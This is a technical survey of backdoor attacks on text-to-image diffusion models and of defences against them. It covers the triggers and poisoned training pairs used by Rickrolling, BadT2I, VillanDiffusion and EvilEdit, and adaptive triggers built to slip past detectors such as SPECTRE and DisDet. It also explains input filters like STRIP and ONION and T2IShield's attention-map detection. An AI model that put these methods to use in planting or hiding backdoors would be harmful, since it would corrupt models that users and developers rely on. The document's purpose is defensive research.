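# Pre-processing and sample-splitting defences against backdoors in text-to-image models

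## Backdoors in text-to-image models and the two ways of removing them

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, the prompt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model. It appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which may be a character, a word, a phrase, a sentence pattern or even a meaning. The model then produces the target, an output the attacker chose in advance. With any other prompt, it draws what the prompt describes. Most research on these backdoors uses Stable Diffusion, a model released openly in 2022.

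Security researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, where a coloured patch on a photograph could force a wrong label. In an image generator, the attacker can choose from many more targets, such as a single fixed picture, a logo in the corner, a cat where the prompt had a dog, or a change from colour to black and white. A global target fills the image, while a local target takes up a patch or a single object. In *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a Hello Kitty picture covering all 512 × 512 pixels as a global target and a patch of 128 × 128 pixels in the top left corner as a local target.

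An attacker could use a backdoor to make harmless-looking prompts produce violent or sexual images. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a less obvious example, in which a model draws speed limit signs whenever the prompt mentions a stop sign, and somebody then uses its pictures to train a traffic-sign recogniser. Backdoors also have legitimate uses. The owner of a dataset can plant one as a watermark, so that a model trained on the data without permission produces the owner's logo when the owner types the trigger. The same removal techniques can therefore protect a user from an attacker or help a copyright infringer hide the evidence.

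### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns them into a sequence of vectors, written c. It comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give a caption and its picture similar vectors. The autoencoder compresses images into a smaller representation and expands them again, which saves a lot of computation. The denoiser, which generates the image, is a U-Net in Stable Diffusion and a transformer in some newer systems.

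Generation starts from random noise. At each step the denoiser takes in the noisy image, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise in the image. The program removes part of that noise and repeats until a picture remains. The denoiser acquired this ability from captioned images to which its trainers had added known noise. Training minimises

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

where ε is the noise that the trainers added, z_t the noisy compressed image at step t, and ε_θ the denoiser's prediction. A poisoned pair, meaning an image and caption that plant a backdoor, needs no other entrance than this formula. If the caption contains the trigger and the image shows the target, ordinary training ties the two together.

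During generation the program also runs the denoiser with an empty prompt, ∅, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)), with s ≥ 1

This step, classifier-free guidance, pushes the picture towards the prompt. If the prompt contains a trigger, guidance pushes the picture towards the target just as strongly.

The text vectors influence the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer inside the denoiser that connects every region of the image with every word. The layer computes queries Q from the image features, and keys K = W_k c and values V = W_v c from the text vectors, where W_k and W_v are matrices of learned weights. Its output is

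CrossAttention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

with d the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ scores each image region against each word. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and softmax converts each region's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each region a weighted average of the words' values. Roughly speaking, a word's key settles where in the image it counts and its value settles what it contributes there. The weights for one word, laid out over the image regions, form its cross-attention map.

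### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate, known in watermarking papers as the watermark success rate, is the share of triggered prompts that yield the target. Researchers use different methods to decide whether an image counts as the target, so rates from different papers are only loosely comparable. Gao and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each target. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 images per attack and ran an off-the-shelf classifier already trained to recognize the target's category.

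Damage to ordinary pictures needs its own measure, and the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard vision network turns each picture into a vector, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors for real images (r) and generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Lower scores are better, but the absolute number depends on the set-up. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) reports 17.05 for clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, while *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) reports 12.97 for the same model. The scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing a clean and a backdoored model within one paper.

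CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two CLIP vectors, usually multiplied by 100. A table headed "CLIP" may contain either of two scores. Some researchers compare the generated picture with its prompt, which gives a clean Stable Diffusion v1.5 a score of about 26. Gao and colleagues compare the generated picture with the real picture for the same caption, and get scores near 90.

### Where a backdoor can sit

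Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder. Their best-known trigger is a Cyrillic o, which looks identical to a Latin o but has a different character code, so a user reading the prompt would not notice it. The altered encoder turns a triggered prompt into nearly the same vectors as a sentence the attacker chose, so a prompt about boats on a lake yields pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The denoiser works normally but receives the wrong description. Because that description replaces the whole prompt, the target is global, though a variant of the attack changes just one attribute of the picture. A scan for non-Latin characters would catch the Cyrillic o but, as the three researchers note, would probably miss emojis and acronyms.

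A backdoor can also be placed in the denoiser. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) fine-tuned it with the text encoder frozen, so that the made-up word "mignneko" produces one fixed image. How well a trigger worked depended on how far it moved the text vectors. "Mignneko" moved them a long way in both caption collections tested, one of celebrity faces and one of Pokémon. "Anonymous" moved them a long way for the celebrity captions but hardly at all for the Pokémon captions, where the model could not distinguish triggered captions from clean ones.

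BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, also fine-tunes the denoiser. Its trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character. With a corner patch as the target, Zhai and colleagues measured success rates of 88.5% to 98.8%. Success rates were lower for swapping one object for another (65.8% for dog to cat, 73% for motorbike to bicycle) and for imposing a style (60.1% to 75.7%). The FID stayed within half a point of the clean model's in every case. They also mapped the trigger's cross-attention for each kind of target. It fell on the patch itself for the patch target, on the nose, whiskers and ears for the cat, and across the entire image for the style. A detector that uses attention maps will therefore find quite different traces for global and local targets.

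Personalisation methods teach an existing model a new subject, such as one particular dog, from a handful of photographs. Textual Inversion adds an entry to the text encoder's dictionary and fits a vector to it, while DreamBooth keeps the existing dictionary and adjusts the denoiser. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) used both methods to plant backdoors, each with four to six photographs that did not match the accompanying words. With Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" came to mean a certain dog while "beautiful" and "car" kept their ordinary senses, and success rates across five kinds of target object were 99% or 100%. With DreamBooth, success rates ranged from 44% to 100%, and the model often produced the wrong thing for clean prompts naming ordinary objects, which a user would notice.

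EvilEdit requires no training. Wang and colleagues edited W_k and W_v directly so that the trigger's keys and values match those of the target. "Beautiful cat" then produces a zebra, while "cat" alone still produces a cat. The edit takes about a second and changes 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. Because the attack uses no poisoned pairs, a defender who inspects the training data will find no evidence of it there. The mathematics comes from concept editing, in which a model's owner changes its weights directly so that a word no longer evokes a given content. Defenders use the same method to disable triggers. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) extends this approach with a light edit of cross-attention that is triggered by a meaning instead of a fixed phrase.

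Wang and colleagues ran four of these attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where the clean model's FID was 16.16:

| Attack | Part changed | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | text encoder | 98.4% | 17.11 |
| BadT2I | denoiser | 47.5% | 16.52 |
| Personalisation | denoiser | 69.8% | 21.06 |
| EvilEdit | W_k and W_v only | 100% | 16.29 |

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison, which their own method won, and two rival methods performed worse in it than in their own papers. Personalisation probably did worse because Wang and colleagues seem to have tested the DreamBooth version, which Huang and colleagues had already recommended against. The number of altered weights they report equals the number in the whole denoiser, which points to that version.

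### What the defender can see and change

Few people can afford to train a text-to-image model, so most download one from a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where anyone may upload. In this first situation, the defender is a user who has the weights of a suspect model, can run any prompt, and can record anything computed inside the model, including attention maps. The user does not have any poisoned pairs and does not know the trigger, the target, or whether a backdoor exists. A customer who pays a contractor to train a model is in much the same position. Chou and colleagues assume that such a user checks image quality on clean data and accepts the model if the FID is good enough, a test that nearly every attack in the table would pass.

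The user can change the prompt before it goes in, and can change the weights. Continuing to train on clean data, the obvious remedy, does little. Zhai and colleagues' corner patch still appeared after 10,000 further steps, with a mean squared error of only 0.068 against the intended patch. EvilEdit survived 1,500 steps, with a success rate that Wang and colleagues put at up to 90% in their introduction and up to 80% in their results. But the backdoor vanished quickly when Zhai and colleagues continued training on clean images whose captions contained the trigger in its original position. Removing a backdoor is fairly easy once the defender knows the trigger, which is why so much effort goes into finding it.

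A user who can reach the model only through a website has just the prompt and the finished picture to work with, and Huang and colleagues think defence is very hard in that case. They are not much more hopeful about a user with full access who searches the text encoder's dictionary for new entries, because the dictionary holds tens of thousands of tokens and nothing marks the added ones.

In the second situation, a developer starts from a clean model and fine-tunes it on a suspect dataset, for instance to imitate an artist's style. Gao and colleagues describe a developer who has every image and caption, keeps the original model for comparison, and controls the whole training run, but does not know which pairs carry the trigger or what it looks like. In their main experiments, a fifth of the pairs carried the trigger. The developer can discard pairs, rewrite captions, observe how the model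 changes during training, and edit the weights afterwards. Gao and colleagues treat this developer as a copyright infringer who wants to disable the data owner's watermark, but an honest developer who collected a stranger's poisoned dataset would have the same information and options.

### Two families of defence

Gao and colleagues divide the existing defences into pre-processing and sample splitting. Pre-processing alters the prompt before it reaches the model, so that the trigger no longer works. Their example is textual perturbation, a 2024 method that makes small random changes to the prompt. It requires no access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger, so even users of a hosted service can apply it. However, it also alters clean prompts, and the backdoor stays in the model, where a trigger in an unaltered prompt can still activate it.

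To remove a backdoor, sample splitting first sorts prompts or training pairs into suspect and clean. The defender then looks for the trigger among the suspect items and edits or retrains the model to disable it. These later steps depend on the sorting being correct. Gao and colleagues give the example of T2IShield, also from 2024, which sorts prompts by their attention maps.

Many detectors only flag a prompt so that the operator can refuse to run it, and they leave the model unrepaired. This report also counts them as sample splitting, although Gao and colleagues' example goes on to remove the backdoor, because both face the same main difficulty of telling triggered samples from clean ones without knowing the trigger.

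A detector can miss a triggered prompt or flag a clean one. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. These measures all depend on where the defender sets the threshold for suspicion, unlike the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

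Precision also depends on how common triggered prompts are. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. In a test on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts, it flags 900 triggered prompts and 50 clean ones, for a precision of 95%. In a service where 10 in 10,000 prompts contain the trigger, it flags 9 triggered prompts and about 500 clean ones. Its precision falls below 2%, although its recall and AUROC do not change.

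## Sorting and cleaning before text-to-image models, 2018–2024

Both families of defence were first developed for classifiers, networks that assign each input one label from a fixed list. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker typically adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. After training, the classifier assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as ships, horses and trucks.

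### Sorting by internal features

The earliest sorting methods, Spectral Signature from 2018 and Activation Clustering from 2019, used the vector that a classifier computes for each image just before it picks a label. In a backdoored classifier, the vectors for the target class tend to form two clusters, one of clean images and one of poisoned images. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data, looks for a second cluster within each class, deletes the images in it and trains again on the rest. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement, on six existing attacks with 150 poisoned images each. SPECTRE removed 96.4% to 100% of the poisoned images and 0.2% of the clean ones.

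They then designed two attacks to evade these defences, an early example of adaptive triggers. They argued that poisoned images cluster because the trigger's signal dominates everything else in the picture and because the classifier learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its ordinary task. Their attacks weaken both effects, so the vector for a poisoned image still reflects what the picture shows and falls among the clean ones. SPECTRE detected 6.9% of the poisoned images from one attack and none from the other. After the classifier was retrained on the cleaned data, the attacks still succeeded on 69.0% and 94.8% of triggered images.

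Stealth lowered the success rate of one of the two attacks, which blends a faint picture into the image. Without any defence, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, against 89.0% for the ordinary version. Both attacks also depended on poisoning only a small number of images. At 1,000 poisoned images, 2% of the dataset, the defences caught far more of them, because the classifier then learns a strong signal for the trigger anyway. The text-to-image experiments of Gao, Zhu and colleagues poisoned ten times that share, so it is unclear whether the same method would work there.

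### Sorting by learning speed

Poisoned images also differ from clean ones in how quickly a classifier learns them. The usual training loss for an image x with label y is the cross-entropy

ℓ = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. A loss near zero means near certainty. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and plotted the loss during training. For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data), while the loss on clean images fell gradually. Stronger attacks were learned faster, which makes sense, since a trigger that always goes with the same label is an easy pattern.

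Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss does not work. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 of them left in the data. If training continues for long, many clean images reach a low loss as well. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore proceeds in three steps:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the defender minimises sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ instead of ℓ, with γ = 0.5. Whenever an image's loss drops below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean images near the barrier, while poisoned images slip through it because the classifier learns them so fast.
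2. The defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining epochs, the defender minimises the average loss on the other 99% and maximises it on the isolated 1%.

The last step, unlearning, breaks the link between trigger and target even though most of the poisoned images are still in the training set. A small sample of poisoned images is enough because the trigger is always linked to the same class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, and accuracy on clean images averaged 84.76%, slightly better than without the defence. Attacks whose triggers blend into the whole picture were harder to remove, and one still had a success rate of 16.23%. When Li and colleagues poisoned 70% of the data, the method failed against two of four attacks, although they reasonably point out that such a dataset should not be used for training.

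Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, described this and similar defences as variations on one scheme. The defender keeps a clean pool of images with trusted labels and a polluted pool of everything else, and has to decide how to fill the pools, whether to update them, and what to do with the polluted one. Anti-Backdoor Learning fills its polluted pool once, so any sorting mistake is permanent. Their own method, Adaptively Splitting Dataset, re-sorts the images at every epoch. It also keeps using the polluted images but ignores their labels, through semi-supervised learning:

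L = Σ_clean L_s(x, y) + λ Σ_polluted L_u(x)

Here L_s is an ordinary loss that uses the label, L_u a loss that needs only the image, and λ a weight. The method starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. Its stages are:

1. Up to epoch 60, the clean pool grows slowly. Every five epochs its quota rises by ten images per class, and the images with the lowest loss fill it.
2. Up to epoch 90, the pool consists of the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class.
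3. Up to epoch 120, the defender adds clean images that are hard to learn. These have a high loss, just like poisoned images, so the loss alone cannot tell them apart. The defender copies the classifier, trains the copy for one epoch on the full dataset with all its labels, and measures how far each image's loss falls. It plummets for poisoned images and hardly moves for the hard clean ones, which then join the clean pool.

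Anti-Backdoor Learning trains the classifier on every label, including the false ones, so a very low loss is suspicious. In Adaptively Splitting Dataset, a low loss instead suggests a clean image, because the classifier learns only the trusted labels and an image with a false label keeps a high loss. The third stage of this method also uses learning speed, which it measures with a copy of the classifier.

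The defence held the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to 1.1%, with 93.3% clean accuracy, about a point below undefended training. The researchers also built an adaptive trigger to make the loss on poisoned and clean images fall by the same amount, but it succeeded only 1.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they had optimised the trigger on a separate clean classifier and suspect that it did not transfer well. The starting images are a more obvious vulnerability. When four of the hundred were poisoned, two of four attacks succeeded about 99% of the time.

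### Re-tests and the methods of 2025

Both defences did much worse against a wider set of attacks. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested them against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. The table gives the attack success rates after each defence for four of the attacks, and the average over all eleven.

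| Attack | What the attacker changes | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Adaptively Splitting Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | adds a patch, false label | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| WaNet | warps the image slightly, false label | 81.2% | 8.8% |
| SIG | adds a wave pattern, keeps the true label | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GCB | leaves the image alone, false label | 100% | 100% |
| Average of eleven | | 43.7% | 45.7% |

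SIG defeats Adaptively Splitting Dataset because SIG's images have correct labels, so distrusting labels doesn't help. Xu and colleagues' own defence averaged 0.2%. It uses a separate CLIP model to score how well each image fits its label, and it also flags images that the suspect classifier learns unusually fast.

Two other splitting methods from 2025 need no trusted images. HARVEY, from Zhao and Wressnegger's *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), trains a classifier to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible. In each of 20 rounds, the classifier trains on the images that look most poisoned and unlearns the rest, until it identifies poisoned images far more reliably than a clean classifier could. The defender then discards the images it flags and trains normally on the rest. No attack in the main tests exceeded a 2% success rate, but with one of the two networks used on CIFAR-10, about a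 third of the discarded images were clean. BSD, from *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), sorts images by meaning as well as by loss. Its average Defense Effectiveness Rating, a score that rewards a lower attack success rate and penalises lost accuracy, was over 20% better than that of earlier defences.

Poisoned images can look like ordinary clean data, so a search for outliers may miss them. *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (ESTI; Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) responds most directly to this problem, which Qi and colleagues had exposed. ESTI sorts images using several backdoored classifiers together with a clean one. It then gives suspect images an extra "trap" label, so the finished classifier sends triggered images to the trap class instead of the attacker's target.

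### Testing and cleaning the input

A user who has only the finished classifier has no training set to sort, but can still examine each input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, exploited the very thing that makes a trigger useful to an attacker, which is that it works on any image. The defender makes N copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different clean picture and runs the classifier on all of them. A blended clean image gets all sorts of labels, whereas a triggered one tends to keep the target label. The entropy of the predictions measures the difference:

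H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for copy n. Low entropy means that the predictions hardly vary, and the defender flags the image if H falls below a threshold. In their worked example, a handwritten 8 gave different answers when blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. With a small square in the corner, the trigger, the same four blends all came out as 7. At a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images.

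The test fails if the blending stops the trigger from working. *MISA* (2021) shows that in some backdoored classifiers of traffic signs and clothing, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap so much that no threshold separates them. When the trigger was placed over the main part of the image, triggered inputs could have higher entropy than clean ones.

STRIP leaves the input alone and only decides whether to trust it. ONION, a defence for text classifiers, removes the suspicious part and is therefore an ancestor of pre-processing. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, noted that nearly all text attacks of the time inserted a word or sentence that did not belong. They used the language model GPT-2 to compute a sentence's perplexity, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. For each word i they calculated

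fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ the perplexity without that word. A large fᵢ means that the sentence reads much better without the word, and ONION deletes every word above a threshold. In a film review about an actor's jump from the little screen to the big one, it deleted the trigger "mn" and, by mistake, the word "screen", which made no difference to the verdict.

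Averaged over five attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one. It helped only when it deleted the trigger. For one attack examined more closely, the success rate was 18% where ONION had deleted the trigger word and 100% where it had missed it, however many other words it had removed. Whole-sentence triggers survived more often, since deleting one word from a fluent sentence does little to lower its perplexity. Recent triggers can have no specific word to delete. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) re-tested ONION on a question-classification dataset and found that three newer attacks, including one that uses an emotional writing style as the trigger, kept success rates of 97.8% to 100%.

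### Triggers in the starting noise

The first backdoors in diffusion models did not involve prompts at all. These models generated faces or small photographs from random noise alone, and the attacker hid the trigger, for example a faint Hello Kitty, in that noise. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, built a detector for this case. Clean starting noise follows a Gaussian distribution, so the detector sorts the noise values into a histogram of 50 bins and compares it with the histogram Q of clean noise:

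KL(P, Q) = Σ_b P_b log(P_b / Q_b)

where P_b and Q_b are the shares of values in bin b. The alarm threshold is the average score of clean noise plus three standard deviations, which lets through 99.8% of clean inputs. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 0.067 and noise with the Hello Kitty scored 0.183. The detector caught every triggered input from the earlier attacks.

Sui and colleagues then trained an adaptive trigger to remove this signal. Triggered inputs scored 0.025 on average, below the 0.031 of clean noise, and 99.9% of them passed the detector. The attack succeeded in 80% to 99.9% of cases with the detector on. A histogram counts values without regard to their position, so a trigger can match the proportions of clean noise and still form a fixed pattern. *TERD* (2024) describes a filter that takes position into account. It reconstructs the trigger from the model, then rejects any noise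 more probable under the triggered distribution than under the clean one.

Neither check would detect a trigger in a prompt. Such a trigger enters through the text vectors c, and the program starts every picture from ordinary Gaussian noise whether or not the prompt contains one.

### Captions instead of classes

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, concludes that detection methods relying on labelled data cannot be applied to diffusion models. The clustering methods look for a second cluster within each class, and Adaptively Splitting Dataset fills its first clean pool class by class, but a text-to-image dataset has captions, most of them unique, instead of classes. STRIP counts predicted labels, and pictures have no direct equivalent. To adapt it, a defender would have to decide when two pictures count as the same, and pictures from one clean prompt already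 differ because each starts from different noise. ONION needs only text, so it could run on prompts without being adapted, but many prompts are strings of keywords, and an odd word does not stand out much in them.

Learning speed seems easier to transfer, because a diffusion model also has a training loss. For a classifier, though, the loss of an image depends only on the image, its label and the current weights. The diffusion loss also depends on the step t, which sets the noise level, and on the noise ε, both of which the program draws afresh each time:

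z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean compressed image and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. At a high noise level z_t is almost pure ε, so the denoiser can get a low loss by nearly copying its input. At a low noise level it has to pick out a faint ε from a nearly clean picture, which is much harder. The same pair can therefore have a small loss in one epoch and a large one in the next, whether or not it is poisoned. A fixed loss threshold such as 0.5 has no clear meaning, and the 1% of pairs with the lowest loss may just be those that were assigned a high noise level. A defender could compare all pairs at the same t and ε, or average over many draws, which would take many more runs of the denoiser. Anti-Backdoor Learning does neither, which probably contributed to its failure in 2025 tests on text-to-image models.

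## 2024: sorting prompts by their attention maps

A text-to-image model computes something for which an image classifier has no equivalent, a cross-attention map for every word of the prompt. The maps appear anew with each picture, so a defender can read them without any training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, used them to build the first detector of triggered prompts for these models. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built EvilEdit.)

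T2IShield assumes the defender is a user with full access to a suspect model. Searching the whole dictionary for triggers is impractical, so T2IShield checks prompts as they arrive. It flags suspicious prompts with an attention test, searches each flagged prompt for the trigger, and edits the model's weights to stop the trigger from working. Attention maps suit detection because they depend on both the text encoder and the denoiser, so tampering with either can change them.

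### How a trigger changes the maps

In a picture made from the clean prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach", each word's attention map followed the part of the picture that the word described. When the prompt also contained a trigger, the maps of all the words had much the same shape. Wang and colleagues call this the assimilation phenomenon. They suggest it happens because a trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own content into the picture.

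The effect differed between the two attacks studied. With Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, the maps for different words matched in both shape and strength. With VillanDiffusion, which alters the denoiser, the shapes matched but some words still drew more attention than others, so the maps looked more like those of a clean prompt.

Rickrolling's training suggests a more concrete cause for its very uniform maps. The encoder pads every prompt to a fixed number of tokens, and Struppek and colleagues trained it to turn a whole triggered prompt into the vectors of the target sentence. If that sentence is short, many words of a longer prompt probably end up with padding vectors, which differ little from one another.

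### The norm test

The denoiser produces a map for each word at each of its 50 steps, and T2IShield first averages a word's maps over all of them. For a prompt of L tokens this leaves L maps, M⁽¹⁾ to M⁽ᴸ⁾. The simpler of its two tests, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation, measures how far these maps lie from their common average M̄:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ √( Σₓ Σᵧ (M⁽ⁱ⁾ₓᵧ − M̄ₓᵧ)² )

The inner sums run over the image regions. The square root of a sum of squares is the Frobenius norm, which extends the ordinary length of a vector to a grid of numbers. If all the maps are identical, F is zero. T2IShield flags a prompt when F falls below 2.5, the value that gave the best average F1 over the two attacks.

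An invented example illustrates F. A clean prompt has four words, and each word's attention map has 16 × 16 regions, the size used in a follow-up from the same group, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The four words' weights must add up to one in every region, so the average map is 0.25 everywhere. Each word dominates a different quarter of the image, with a weight of 0.70 there and 0.10 elsewhere. Each map then differs from the average by 0.45 in 64 regions and by 0.15 in the other 192, so the norm of the difference is √(64 × 0.45² + 192 × 0.15²) = 4.16. All four words give the same value, so F is 4.16.

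| Invented prompt | Weights | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | each word 0.70 in its own quarter, 0.10 elsewhere | 4.16 | passes |
| Triggered, maps alike in shape and strength | each word 0.34 in its own quarter, 0.22 elsewhere | 0.83 | flagged |
| Triggered, maps alike in shape only | trigger 0.55 everywhere, other words 0.15 | 2.40 | flagged |
| The same with a slightly stronger trigger | trigger 0.58 everywhere, other words 0.14 | 2.64 | passes |

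The second row resembles Rickrolling and the last two resemble VillanDiffusion. In the last row all four maps are flat, so the assimilation is complete, yet the prompt passes as clean because the norm mixes differences in shape with differences in strength. A trigger that takes a large share of the attention therefore raises F. In Wang and colleagues' data, the scores of triggered prompts likewise formed two separate peaks, with Rickrolling's lower and VillanDiffusion's closer to the clean prompts and overlapping with them.

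### The covariance test

The second test, Covariance Discriminant Analysis, looks at how the maps vary together instead of how much they vary in total. It works as follows:

1. It flattens each map into a list of numbers, 256 for a map of 16 × 16, and shortens the list to 20 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
2. It computes the covariance matrix of the shortened maps Sᵢ around their mean S̄, which has 20 rows and 20 columns whatever the length of the prompt: C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ
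3. It takes the logarithm of this matrix. If C = UΣUᵀ, where Σ holds the eigenvalues (the amount of variation along each direction) and U the directions themselves, then log(C) = U log(Σ) Uᵀ.
4. It passes the result to linear discriminant analysis, a classifier trained on examples of both kinds. This finds the line along which clean and triggered prompts lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

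The log-Euclidean mapping takes the logarithm of each covariance matrix because covariance matrices do not form a flat space, and subtracting one from another can give a matrix that is not a covariance matrix. Subtracting their logarithms does not cause this problem, so a linear classifier can handle them. If a prompt has 20 tokens or fewer, at least one eigenvalue is zero. Zero has no logarithm, so a program has to substitute a small positive number.

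The invented prompts show why the covariance test should do better on VillanDiffusion. The clean prompt's maps vary equally in three directions, with an eigenvalue of 7.68 for each. The maps in the last row of the table vary in just one, with eigenvalues of 12.4, 0 and 0. The norm test lets that prompt through because it measures only the total variation. The covariance test can detect that nearly all of the variation lies along one direction, and the logarithm exaggerates the difference by turning a tiny eigenvalue into a large negative number.

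### Detection results

Wang and colleagues ran both attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by real users. They set the threshold and trained the classifier on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts, then tested them on another 3,000 of each. The test prompts had different triggers and targets from the training prompts, with four triggers for each attack, but used the same two attacks.

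The last column of the table is estimated from precision and recall. This assumes that each attack's test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as the whole test set did.

| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% | 8% |
| Norm | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% | 49% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 3% |
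| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 23% |

The covariance test has a better average F1 than the norm test, 88.9% against 86.5%, because it gains more on VillanDiffusion than it loses on Rickrolling. The norm test's F1 of 78% on VillanDiffusion probably means that it flagged about half of the clean prompts given to those models. The same threshold flagged far fewer clean prompts with Rickrolling, possibly because VillanDiffusion's training on celebrity portraits altered the denoiser's maps for ordinary prompts too.

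On a high-end graphics card, the norm test takes 9.4 milliseconds per prompt and the covariance test takes 11.7, not counting the time to generate the image. Both tests average the maps over all 50 steps, so they can't start until the denoiser has finished. The follow-up paper put the total time at about 3.2 seconds per prompt. An operator who catches a trigger can withhold the finished image but saves no computation.

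### Finding the trigger by halving the prompt

Once a test has flagged a prompt, T2IShield looks for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half. The idea is that the half with the trigger will still produce the target, while the other half will not. Suppose that "latte" is the trigger in the eight-word prompt "old man with glasses near the beach latte". The program already has the picture from the full prompt, which shows the target. It then continues like this:

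1. It generates a picture from "old man with glasses" and compares it with the original. They differ, so it tries "near the beach latte", which gives the target again.
2. It splits that half. "Near the" gives something else, and "beach latte" gives the target.
3. It splits again. "Beach" gives a beach and "latte" gives the target, so "latte" is the trigger.

If at some stage neither half resembles the original picture, the program drops the prompt as a false alarm. To compare pictures, Wang and colleagues tried CLIP and DINOv2, another vision network, with five similarity thresholds each. CLIP was better at every threshold, they think because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP. Its best result was an F1 of 86.4% on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts, at a threshold of 0.85.

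The search took an average of 39 seconds per prompt on an older graphics card, where one picture took 14 seconds. That is enough time for fewer than three pictures, and the example above needs six, so many of the timed searches must have ended early, or the program must have generated its comparison pictures with faster settings. Wang and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable because only the few flagged prompts go through the search, but the number flagged depends on the false alarm rate. In a service that handles 10,000 prompts, 10 of them triggered, a 3% rate would send about 300 clean prompts to the search and add roughly three hours to the 39 hours needed to generate the pictures. At 23%, the search would add about 25 hours.

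The search can also mistake an ordinary word for a trigger. Many prompts are a strong subject followed by style keywords, such as "Batman, highly detailed, sharp focus". Each time the search halves this prompt, the half containing "Batman" still gives a picture of Batman, so the search may well settle on that word. This mistake is more serious than a false alarm in the first test, because the next stage deletes the word's meaning from the model. A missed trigger does less harm than it would in a defence that only detects triggers, because one successful search is enough to disable a trigger for every later prompt.

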